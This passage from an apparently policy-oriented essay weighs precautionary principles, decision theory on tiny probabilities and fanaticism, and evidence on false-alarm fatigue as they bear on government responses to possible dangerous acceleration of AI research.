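2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
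3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Maximin selects a halt on the illustrative ladder. The test case comes close to meeting the first condition, since the estimates differ by a factor of ten. A measured doubling also makes the threat reasonably realistic. The second condition is much more doubtful, because anyone who agrees with Amodei that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years cares a great deal about the gains a halt would delay.

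The third condition is also a problem, because it requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. In the illustrative ladder, a halt still leaves a total loss of 650 if the danger is real, so a halt by one country doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. An international halt that removed nearly all of the danger would come much closer.

Officials can also give worst cases extra weight without using maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a wish to avoid risk supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If so, officials could reasonably remain cautious even after better data gave them a firm estimate of the probabilities.

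The next table applies the three versions to the test case.

| Measure | Weak version | Strong version | Catastrophic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Forbidden if uncertainty is the only reason | Forbidden | Hard to justify |
| Reporting and evaluators | Required if cost-effective | Required as a minimum | Supported, because they keep later options open |
| Waiting period or cap | Permitted, and required if cost-effective | Permitted, but too weak if the company bears the burden of proof | Permitted, but too weak if Gardiner's conditions hold |
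| Halt | Permitted, and required only if nothing cheaper meets the safety goal | Required until the company shows that its research is safe | Required only if Gardiner's conditions hold |

### Whether the weak version is trivial

The history of asbestos and the debate over a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, suggest that not everyone accepts the weak version's claim that regulators can act without absolute proof. Sunstein has called this version sensible but trivial, on the grounds that everyone already accepts it. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which complained that the California bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". They also quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who would postpone regulating existential risk until regulators know more. The weak version rules out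 postponing regulation because of uncertainty alone, but it doesn't rule out McGinnis's other argument, that regulation would sacrifice large and fairly certain benefits.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the weak version also limits how officials may decide. Officials who insist on a method that requires precise probabilities will never act if nobody has them. In the test case, they can reach some conclusions without a precise probability. On the illustrative ladder, reporting at least breaks even at every probability from 5% to 50%, and a halt is not worth its extra cost at any of them. Only the cases for evaluators, the waiting period and the cap depend on which estimate is right.

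### Whether the strong version forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that it gives no guidance, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. In the test case, continuing the research might lead to a catastrophe, while halting it might delay life-saving medicines or let a less careful rival take the lead. If any threat of harm is enough to require precautions, the principle forbids both continuing and halting.

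Sunstein argues that people often overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so deaths from an AI disaster seem worse than the same number of deaths from a delayed cure. They also pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and may ignore how unlikely a danger is. These biases could also affect opponents of regulation, if a vivid story about losing to China distracts them from a less familiar risk.

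Alan Randall, an economist, replies that Sunstein's argument works only if trivial risks trigger the principle and if acting is about as dangerous as not acting. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious harm, and in many past cases inaction was much more dangerous than action. Randall's reply is a good defence of reporting, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but a weak defence of a long halt by one country, because a reckless rival's lead could also be catastrophic.

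### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a more formal objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions that Peterson showed to be inconsistent:

- **Precaution:** if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, choose the one less likely to do so. This applies only when neither risk is negligible and the difference is large enough.
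- **The Archimedean condition:** if a less good ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** never prefer an option that turns out no better than another in any circumstances.
- **Total order:** rank all the options consistently.

The conflict comes mainly from the first two conditions. Suppose a cap makes slow medical progress more likely and a catastrophe less likely. The Archimedean condition implies that some reduction in the risk of catastrophe would leave officials indifferent between having the cap and not having it. The precautionary condition rules out indifference if that reduction is large enough to count, because the cap is safer.

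Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson assumes people can list every possible outcome, even though precaution may matter most when they can't. The Archimedean condition also implies that people can trade catastrophes against ordinary benefits, which many supporters of precaution deny.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that these objections don't remove the problem, because a similar contradiction arises even if officials can't compare every probability or rank every option. One result concerns a precautionary rule under which two options with the same chance of catastrophe must both be acceptable. That rule conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be less likely. For example, if two waiting periods are equally safe but one delays fewer medicines, officials should choose that one. Stewart acknowledges that supporters of precaution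 could drop the requirement that both options be acceptable and let ordinary benefits break ties.

The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who would always put safety from catastrophe first, but a government that weighs the downsides of precaution doesn't accept Peterson's precautionary condition. At a 10% probability of danger, for example, the illustrative ladder ranks reporting above a halt, although a halt is much safer.

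### Precaution in proportion

Steel intends his version of the principle to avoid both paralysis and triviality. Officials specify a harm, how much evidence of it they need and a precaution, then adjust the three to fit one another. Steel calls this proportionality. It requires *consistency*, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it, and *efficiency*, meaning that officials choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

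In the test case, suppose officials want to prevent a catastrophe and require only a scientifically plausible way it could happen before acting. The reported doubling meets this standard. Reporting passes the consistency test if officials keep sensitive details secret, since it is then hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe. A 60-day waiting period probably passes too, because it would use up only part of the American lead over China. A long halt by one country fails, because it is also plausible that a less careful rival would take the lead and cause the catastrophe.

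Officials could make a halt consistent with the principle by demanding stronger evidence. If they had good evidence that the acceleration was dangerous but only a plausible story about the rival, the principle would support a halt without also opposing it. They could also negotiate an agreement that restrained the rival. Steel's test therefore supports something like the response ladder, with a higher standard of evidence for measures that could themselves cause a disaster.

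The test works reasonably well here, but it leaves two large decisions to officials. They must choose the safety target before they can identify the cheapest precaution, and judge which mechanisms for disaster are plausible. People with a stake in the answer can usually think of a plausible mechanism for the disaster they want to emphasise.

Randall's version adds a reason to start with measures that produce information. It calls for a stronger remedy when the threat is more serious and the evidence is better, but accepts a less serious threat and weaker evidence if the remedy will itself generate evidence. Governments can therefore introduce reporting and evaluators early, even if officials doubt that these would prevent much harm directly.

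### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors argued in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible harm is *ruin*, meaning a total and irreversible loss. A gambler who loses everything can't win it back on the next bet. Even a small risk of ruin adds up when it is repeated. If each new generation of AI models had a 2% chance of causing ruin, the total risk would be about 11% over six generations and would approach certainty over enough of them.

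Taleb and his co-authors limit the ruin argument to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would ban crops that could spread their genes widely, but use ordinary risk analysis for small-scale nuclear power. AI could meet this condition. Kolt and colleagues note that many products rely on the same few models, so the products may fail together. They also note that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks. The ruin argument therefore more plausibly applies to a model that directs research across a company's computers than to one working alone on a narrow task.

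It is hard to tell from the argument where precaution should stop, because nearly everything has some chance of contributing to ruin. Peterson once proposed a rule that removes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome. On the illustrative ladder, it would remove every option, including a halt. Boyer-Kassem explains that most versions of the precautionary principle avoid this by ignoring negligible risks. But someone must then decide how small a risk has to be to be ignored, which is part of the wider dispute about tiny probabilities.

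The cumulative risk also approaches certainty only if the risk from each generation doesn't shrink fast enough. If the 2% risk halved with each generation, the total would stay below 4%, however many generations followed. The ruin argument is therefore strongest against a company that keeps building more capable models without making them safer. It supports delaying each new generation until the safety work is done, which is closer to an adaptive speed limit than to a permanent ban.

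### What the European Commission added

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. It covers risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, but a government could adapt most of it to AI. It offers guidance and does not change the law.

Officials begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and states what remains uncertain. They should consider a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is then a political choice, and the answer may be to do nothing or to fund research. If officials do act, the European Commission expects their measures to meet several standards:

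- **Proportionality:** measures should fit the chosen level of protection and not aim for zero risk. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response.
- **Non-discrimination:** officials should treat comparable situations alike.
- **Consistency:** measures should resemble those in similar areas where the science is complete.
- **Costs and benefits:** officials should compare acting with not acting, in the short and long run, and may give health more weight than money.
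- **Review:** measures are provisional, and officials should revise them as the science develops.

In the test case, this approach supports introducing reporting and evaluators immediately, and perhaps a waiting period while research into the causes of the doubling continues. The non-discrimination standard is especially useful because the company in the test case gave an evaluator access, and a rule that applied only to that company would give its rivals a reason to keep evaluators out.

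The Commission ties the end of a provisional measure to scientific progress, not to a date. International trade rules on food safety, which the Commission cites, also require governments to seek the missing evidence, and under those rules a tight budget doesn't excuse excessive delay. An AI restriction could still stay in place indefinitely, because some of the missing evidence may be impossible to get. A fixed review date would at least force officials to explain why they were keeping the restriction.

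The Commission is also cautious about reversing the burden of proof. European law already reverses it for products such as medicines and pesticides, so companies must show that these are safe before selling them. For other products, officials may place the burden on a producer in a particular case, but this "cannot be made a general rule".

### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk. Their argument has three main steps:

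1. **Precaution is a general principle of international law.** It appears in many environmental treaties and has spread to public health and food safety.
2. **It can require action as well as permit it.** In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must take precautions when evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
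3. **The right to life makes the duty apply to AI.** The United Nations Human Rights Committee expects states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. In a 2022 case against Australia, it considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.

Human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, but Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must protect people, including those abroad, from companies on its territory.

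Each step is open to challenge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee has explicitly supported a "precautionary approach", but also for environmental threats. For threats to particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk", which would be hard to show for dangerous acceleration. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills.

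A duty to regulate AI on these grounds is therefore a reasonable proposal for how the law should develop, but not yet settled law. Even if a court accepted it, governments would still have a lot of choice. Druzin and colleagues describe a duty to assess risks and to set up a system for licensing and supervising dangerous activities, but they leave the form of regulation open. Reporting and outside evaluators would partly meet that duty, and the argument does not specifically require a cap or a halt.

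The law supports precaution more firmly as a defence for governments that choose to act. In a case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted foreign AI products could make a similar argument if another country challenged the restriction, though it would still have to meet its other trade obligations.

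## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous losses should drive policy

Every threshold on the illustrative ladder depends on L, the assumed loss, which most of the examples so far set at 1,000. People who worry about human extinction would choose a far larger number, and the thresholds fall sharply as L grows.

| Measure | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000,000 | L = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 20 million |
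| Outside evaluators | 10% | 0.01% | 1 in 10 million |
| Waiting period | 16% | 0.016% | 1 in 6 million |
| Cap on computing power | 30% | 0.03% | 1 in 3 million |
| Halt | 68% | 0.07% | 1 in 1.5 million |

If L is a million, a government should order a halt once the probability of dangerous acceleration passes 0.07%, and all five thresholds are below 0.1%. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, so in practice the government would either do nothing or order a halt.

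Evidence would hardly matter either. An official who initially put the probability of the danger at 10% would keep supporting a halt until they saw reassuring evidence that was about 160 times as likely without the danger as with it. A clean result from the 80%/20% audit is only four times as likely.

### The mugger's offer

*Fanaticism* is the view that any chance, however small, of a large enough outcome outweighs a modest outcome that is certain. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept fanaticism unless there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be.

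The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the best-known example, "Pascal's mugging". In the original version, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger both has such powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is only one.

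Pascal reasons better earlier in the conversation, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times the money. If his probability had kept falling as fast as the promises grew, the mugger would have gained nothing by promising more. Pascal's mistake, if it is one, is to name a single probability that covers promises of any size.

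### Recklessness, timidity or going in circles

Fanaticism can seem absurd, but its alternatives are also hard to accept. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and slightly lowers the chance that the ticket works.

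| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in a billion trillion |

Each trade looks favorable on its own, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles is *reckless*, *timid* or *intransitive*. A reckless theory implies that the person should accept every trade, which is essentially fanaticism. A timid theory implies that they should refuse some trade, however much it raises the payoff and even if it barely lowers the chance of winning. An intransitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before but does not rank the last above the first.

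The same choice arises for losses. A reckless government would accept any certain harm to avoid a small enough chance of a large enough catastrophe. A timid one might prefer a risk of a disaster that would kill billions to a very slightly higher risk of one that would kill millions. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses.

### The case for fanaticism

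*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that people's instincts about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose additional good counts for less as the total good in the world approaches some limit. Whether a gamble is worth taking today, or whether an official should impose a cap, could then depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which nobody can change.

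But fanaticism leads to bad decisions of its own. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected value of the prize is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. A player who maximises expected value would therefore trade any prize they won for a new game on slightly worse terms, and so would always end up with a worse game than the one they started with.

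Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes from puzzles like these that rationality permits a range of attitudes and rules out only the most complete forms of fanaticism and its opposite. But Tarsney thinks that in practice people should often act like expected value maximisers, because everyone is very uncertain about how much good and bad there is in parts of the world their choice can't affect. When that uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value is also at least as likely to reach any given level of total value, so even cautious people should prefer it.

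Roughly, the long shot is the better choice if its chance of success exceeds the value of the safe option divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. If the spread equals a billion lives and the safe option saves 1,000, the long shot needs a chance above one in a million. But the calculation adds up value impartially across all people and animals, including those long dead, and many voters would not accept that as a basis for policy.

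### Rounding down to zero

Others would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Monton (2019) recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* because people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor or close to death. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* compares several proposed cut-offs. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignored. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. With L at a billion, Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs would prevent a halt based on odds of 1 in a million, but Monton's would not.

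The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore small probabilities because nobody can calculate with perfect precision. He reasons that if they may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, they may also ignore one whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new cut-off would need a margin of error too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore outcomes of any probability.

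A more practical problem is that anyone can make a large risk look small by dividing it up. A 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, is about a 1 in 365,000 chance on any given day, which is below both Buffon's cut-off and Condorcet's. Officials can avoid this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes, up to a fixed *total* probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this tail discounting and consider it more defensible than a simple cut-off but still implausibly timid.

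Monton also argues that people live only once, so their results may never average out to the expected value. This is less persuasive for governments, which make many decisions. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that over a long series of choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time. But a government would need to make thousands of similar decisions before 1-in-1,500 risks averaged out, and a catastrophe could end the series early.

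### When the worst cases dominate the average

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy that doesn't require anyone to name an absurd stake. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he used 22 scientific studies to make what he called "unbelievably crude" estimates of warming over about two centuries. He put the chance of more than 10°C at around 5% and the chance of more than 20°C at around 1%. Such a distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse.

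The next table uses invented numbers to show why this matters. Each tenfold increase in the loss makes it 100 times less likely in the thin-tailed case, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

| Loss | Thin tail: probability | Adds to expected loss | Fat tail: probability | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2% | 200 |
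| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 0.4% | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 0.08% | 800 |

With a thin tail, officials can stop after two rows and the expected loss barely changes. With a fat tail, each row adds more to the expected loss than the one before. If officials count losses only up to 10,000, the expected loss is 300, which is borderline for a cap. If they count losses up to 100,000, it is 700, which is enough for a halt.

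According to Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss has no limit under certain conditions. Extreme disasters are so rare that people can't learn their probabilities well from experience, and this uncertainty itself fattens the tail of the probability distribution. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to add a figure similar to the value placed on a human life, but for civilisation as a whole, and the results depended heavily on that figure.

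Nordhaus (2010) replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" about the type of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The thin-tailed columns show a case where it fails. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. Nobody knows how fat the tail is for AI, so the theorem gives officials a reason to check whether their conclusion depends on how far into the tail they counted, but it doesn't show that they should order a halt.

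### Whether acceleration warnings are Pascalian

Warnings about AI involve far larger probabilities than Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth. Tarsney cites a study in which the median specialist in catastrophic risks put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 1%. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a catastrophe at 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed. These estimates may be badly wrong, but they are too large for officials to dismiss as tiny probabilities.

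The probability that matters for choosing a measure is how much the measure would change the chance of disaster, not the chance of disaster itself. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* distinguishes the objection that the risks are too low to consider from the objection that nobody's actions make enough difference to them. Kosonen rejects both, but a government could reject the first and still accept the second for a particular measure.

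How much the probability changes depends on who acts. Tarsney cites an estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar had the same effect, a donor with $3,500 would reduce the risk by about 1 in 3 billion, while a government with $10 billion would reduce it by 1 in 1,000. On the illustrative ladder, suppose L stands for a one-in-five chance of losing 5,000. An official who puts the probability of dangerous acceleration at 10% then faces a 2% chance of that loss. A waiting period would remove a tenth of that chance, or 0.2 percentage points, so it would have a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the loss. That is well within the range that ordinary public safety policy deals with.

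A measure becomes Pascalian when it barely works and only the huge stakes justify it. Suppose companies evade a cap so thoroughly that it averts only a thousandth of the loss officials expected. If L is 1,000, the cap is never worth its cost. If L is a million, its threshold is 30%, the same as for a cap that works when L is 1,000. When the expected effect is this small, officials also can't be confident that the cap would reduce the danger rather than increase it, for example by driving research abroad.

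Ignoring all small changes would be a mistake too. Suppose 100 measures would each reduce a 20% risk by a tenth of a percentage point. An official who dismissed every change that small would reject them all, although together they would halve the risk. Tarsney shows that a general rule of this kind leads to circular rankings. Tail discounting doesn't help here, because a 20% chance of catastrophe is too large to fall in the part of the tail that officials ignore.

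The EA Forum page compares work on large risks to voting, where one person also has only a small chance of changing the result. Others point to seatbelts and bicycle helmets. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing them isn't fanatical but denies that this justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so the analogy works well for a reporting rule but poorly for a halt.

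### How large the stakes really are

The largest estimates of L come from counting future generations. If 10 billion people would otherwise live in each century for the next billion years, extinction would prevent 100 quadrillion lives. Tarsney calculates that, on cautious assumptions about risk, a dollar spent preventing engineered pandemics would then save about four lives on average.

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objections Tarsney discusses, points out that surviving this century doesn't secure the next billion years. If humanity faces a constant 1% risk of extinction in every later century, it can expect to last about 99 more centuries. That is roughly a trillion lives, 100,000 times fewer than if it lasted the full billion years. With a one-in-six risk, it can expect only five more centuries. People who think the future will always be very dangerous should therefore put a lower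 value on surviving any one danger. Tarsney adds that future populations may be much smaller than the planet could support, and that astronomical estimates often come from models that leave out such complications.

The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which better technology and settlements on other planets would make extinction very unlikely. Tarsney considers it overconfident to put the probability of this below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a billion safe years would add 100 trillion lives to the average, 100 times the figure based on a constant 1% risk. But this reply depends on a small chance that an optimistic model is right, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects fanaticism.

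Governments can take AI risk seriously without settling this argument. Jones's estimates of how much to spend on reducing it rely on the value people alive today place on their own lives. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

### Claims that compete for the same government

Unlike a philosopher, who can consider one gamble at a time, a government hears from many people who each say that their danger outweighs everything else. In Jones's example, the best level of spending on AI risk was 15.8% of national output. If seven unrelated dangers each justified that much, the total would exceed national output.

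Citizens also disagree about what counts as a loss. Some care about people in the distant future as much as about their own children, while others think governments should serve people who are alive. A government would be imposing one of these views on everyone if it either set L at a billion because of future generations or ignored them entirely.

If a government weighs every warning by multiplying the claimed loss by its probability, anyone can exploit it by claiming a large enough loss. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger who has read the research on extinction. He tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly plague, and that buying the mugger a pint will pay the electricity bill of the brewery developing the vaccine. The descendant puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying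 the pint saves ten lives on average.

Lobbyists on either side of the AI debate can do the same. If officials accept both sides' claims about the stakes at face value, the decision depends on the ratio of two guesses, and the larger guess is especially likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

### Rules a government could use

A *probability floor* would let officials ignore claims below some level, such as 1 in 10,000 over ten years. It would let them dismiss Balfour's mugger, but it would hardly affect the debate about acceleration, where informed estimates are far higher. The floor should apply to the total probability of a catastrophe by every route, so that people can't divide a risk into parts that each fall below it.

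Governments should treat guesses differently from measured risks. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* uses this distinction to defend rounding some probabilities down to zero. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth about once every 150 million years, or a 1 in 1.5 million chance per century. That probability is small but well supported by evidence, and a telescope to look for such asteroids is cheap. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who treat a possibility as having zero probability won't accept any bet on it, however good the odds. A government that treated the asteroid risk this way would refuse to buy the telescope.

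A *capped loss* would do more to keep the response ladder usable. With a maximum L of 10,000, an official who put the probability of dangerous acceleration at 5% could support a cap on computing power but not a halt, which would require 6.8%. The drawback is that the government would respond too timidly to the largest losses, because it would treat all losses above the maximum as equally bad. It could reduce this problem by using the full size of the loss to break ties between measures. A legislature might base the maximum on the loss of everyone now alive. That figure is still a value judgement, but voters can see it and change it.

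Comparing AI with other catastrophic risks can sometimes remove the size of the loss, L, from the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 billion spent on AI evaluators would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 20,000, and that the same sum spent on preventing pandemics would reduce it by 1 in 100,000. Spending on evaluators would be five times as effective, however bad extinction would be. But the comparison doesn't show how much to spend in total, and it is only as reliable as the two estimates of risk reduction.

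Officials could also *demand a stated mechanism*, requiring anyone who asks for a restriction to explain how the disaster would happen, how the measure would prevent it and what evidence would lower their estimate of the risk. Balfour's mugger can answer the first two questions, so a story alone isn't enough, but an official could check the story by calling the brewery. Someone who wants a halt on AI research might predict that each new model will speed up researchers by more than the last one did, and agree to lower their estimate if the next two models don't. Opponents who warn that a halt would give a rival permanent control should have to make a prediction too.

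## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

A government that acts on moderate probabilities of danger will sometimes restrict AI research when there was none, and companies and voters may then take its next warning less seriously. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, after Aesop's fable about a boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore him when a wolf really comes.

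Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to the fable. If each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work worth $10 apiece, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false even if he judged the odds perfectly, but the villagers gave up on him after two or three.

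### Two ways to count false alarms

The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event follows. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-events that draw a warning. The two can be very different, as in this invented record of 1,000 days:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| **No warning** | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

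The false alarm ratio is 45 out of 60, or 75%, while the false alarm rate is 45 out of 980, or about 5%. People who receive warnings mostly notice the ratio, because they don't count the quiet days without an alarm.

Researchers often confuse the terms "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio". *False alarms and close calls* gives a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, but this figure is the ratio, meaning that about three in four warnings came without a confirmed tornado.

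The 38% figure for Epoch AI's acceleration detector is its false alarm rate. In the earlier example, where the pace of progress had doubled in 10% of situations, that rate gives a false alarm ratio of 79%, meaning that 79% of alarms would be false. If the pace had doubled in only 1% of situations, the ratio would be 98%. When an event is rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can therefore be false even if its false alarm rate is fairly low.

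### Laboratory experiments

In work on false alarms published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat and then threatened them again. They tended to be less afraid the second time. But less fear doesn't necessarily make people less careful, so later experiments looked at decisions.

LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, and LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, report the same experiment. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students got advice from a computer, which recommended salt at a different probability for each group. Some students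 also saw the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 people.

| Computer advises salt at | False alarm ratio | Trust, from 1 to 6 (advice only) | Expected cost per night (advice only) | Expected cost per night (advice and probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.3 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.4 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.6 | $1,042 | $997 |

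Up to a point, students trusted the computer somewhat more and made better decisions when it gave fewer false alarms. But at the 40% threshold, it missed many freezing nights, and students followed its advice less closely.

Stating the probability helped much more than reducing false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, which was not statistically significant. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved $59, nearly half the gap between what students achieved with advice alone and the best possible result. However, the students were playing for a few dollars, and no lives were at risk.

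### Tornado deaths and surveys

The strongest evidence for the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from tornado warnings in the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004. The study found that a ratio one standard deviation higher increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, with other factors held constant.

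Casualty records don't show what people did when they heard a warning, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 storms or tornado warnings to ask. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%.

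The respondents didn't seem to know that their local warnings were often wrong. Most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. These ratings did not predict what they did. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system made more errors had less trust in the National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings. People with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged trust.

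In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage point in the perceived ratio. Asked how they would react after a false alarm, 58% agreed they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess those warnings.

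### Two hurricanes that missed

Evacuating is much more expensive than spending half an hour in a basement, so false alarms that lead to evacuations might do more to make people ignore later warnings. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports a survey of residents taken less than two weeks after Fran, including 271 people in two South Carolina towns.

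About 42% had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Hurricane Fran, so the first false alarm didn't stop people from leaving the second time. But Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left without Bertha. Only a few of those who said they wouldn't evacuate for another hurricane blamed earlier false alarms, while more thought their homes were safe.

The governor's authority was weaker than these figures suggest. Nearly half of the residents said their next decision about evacuating would depend on circumstances such as the storm's strength and path, and fewer than 2% of this group mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. Residents relied heavily on the Weather Channel on television. Dow concluded that the false alarms had hardly changed evacuation decisions but that officials had lost credibility. People kept responding to the danger because they had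 another way to learn about it.

### Why the results conflict

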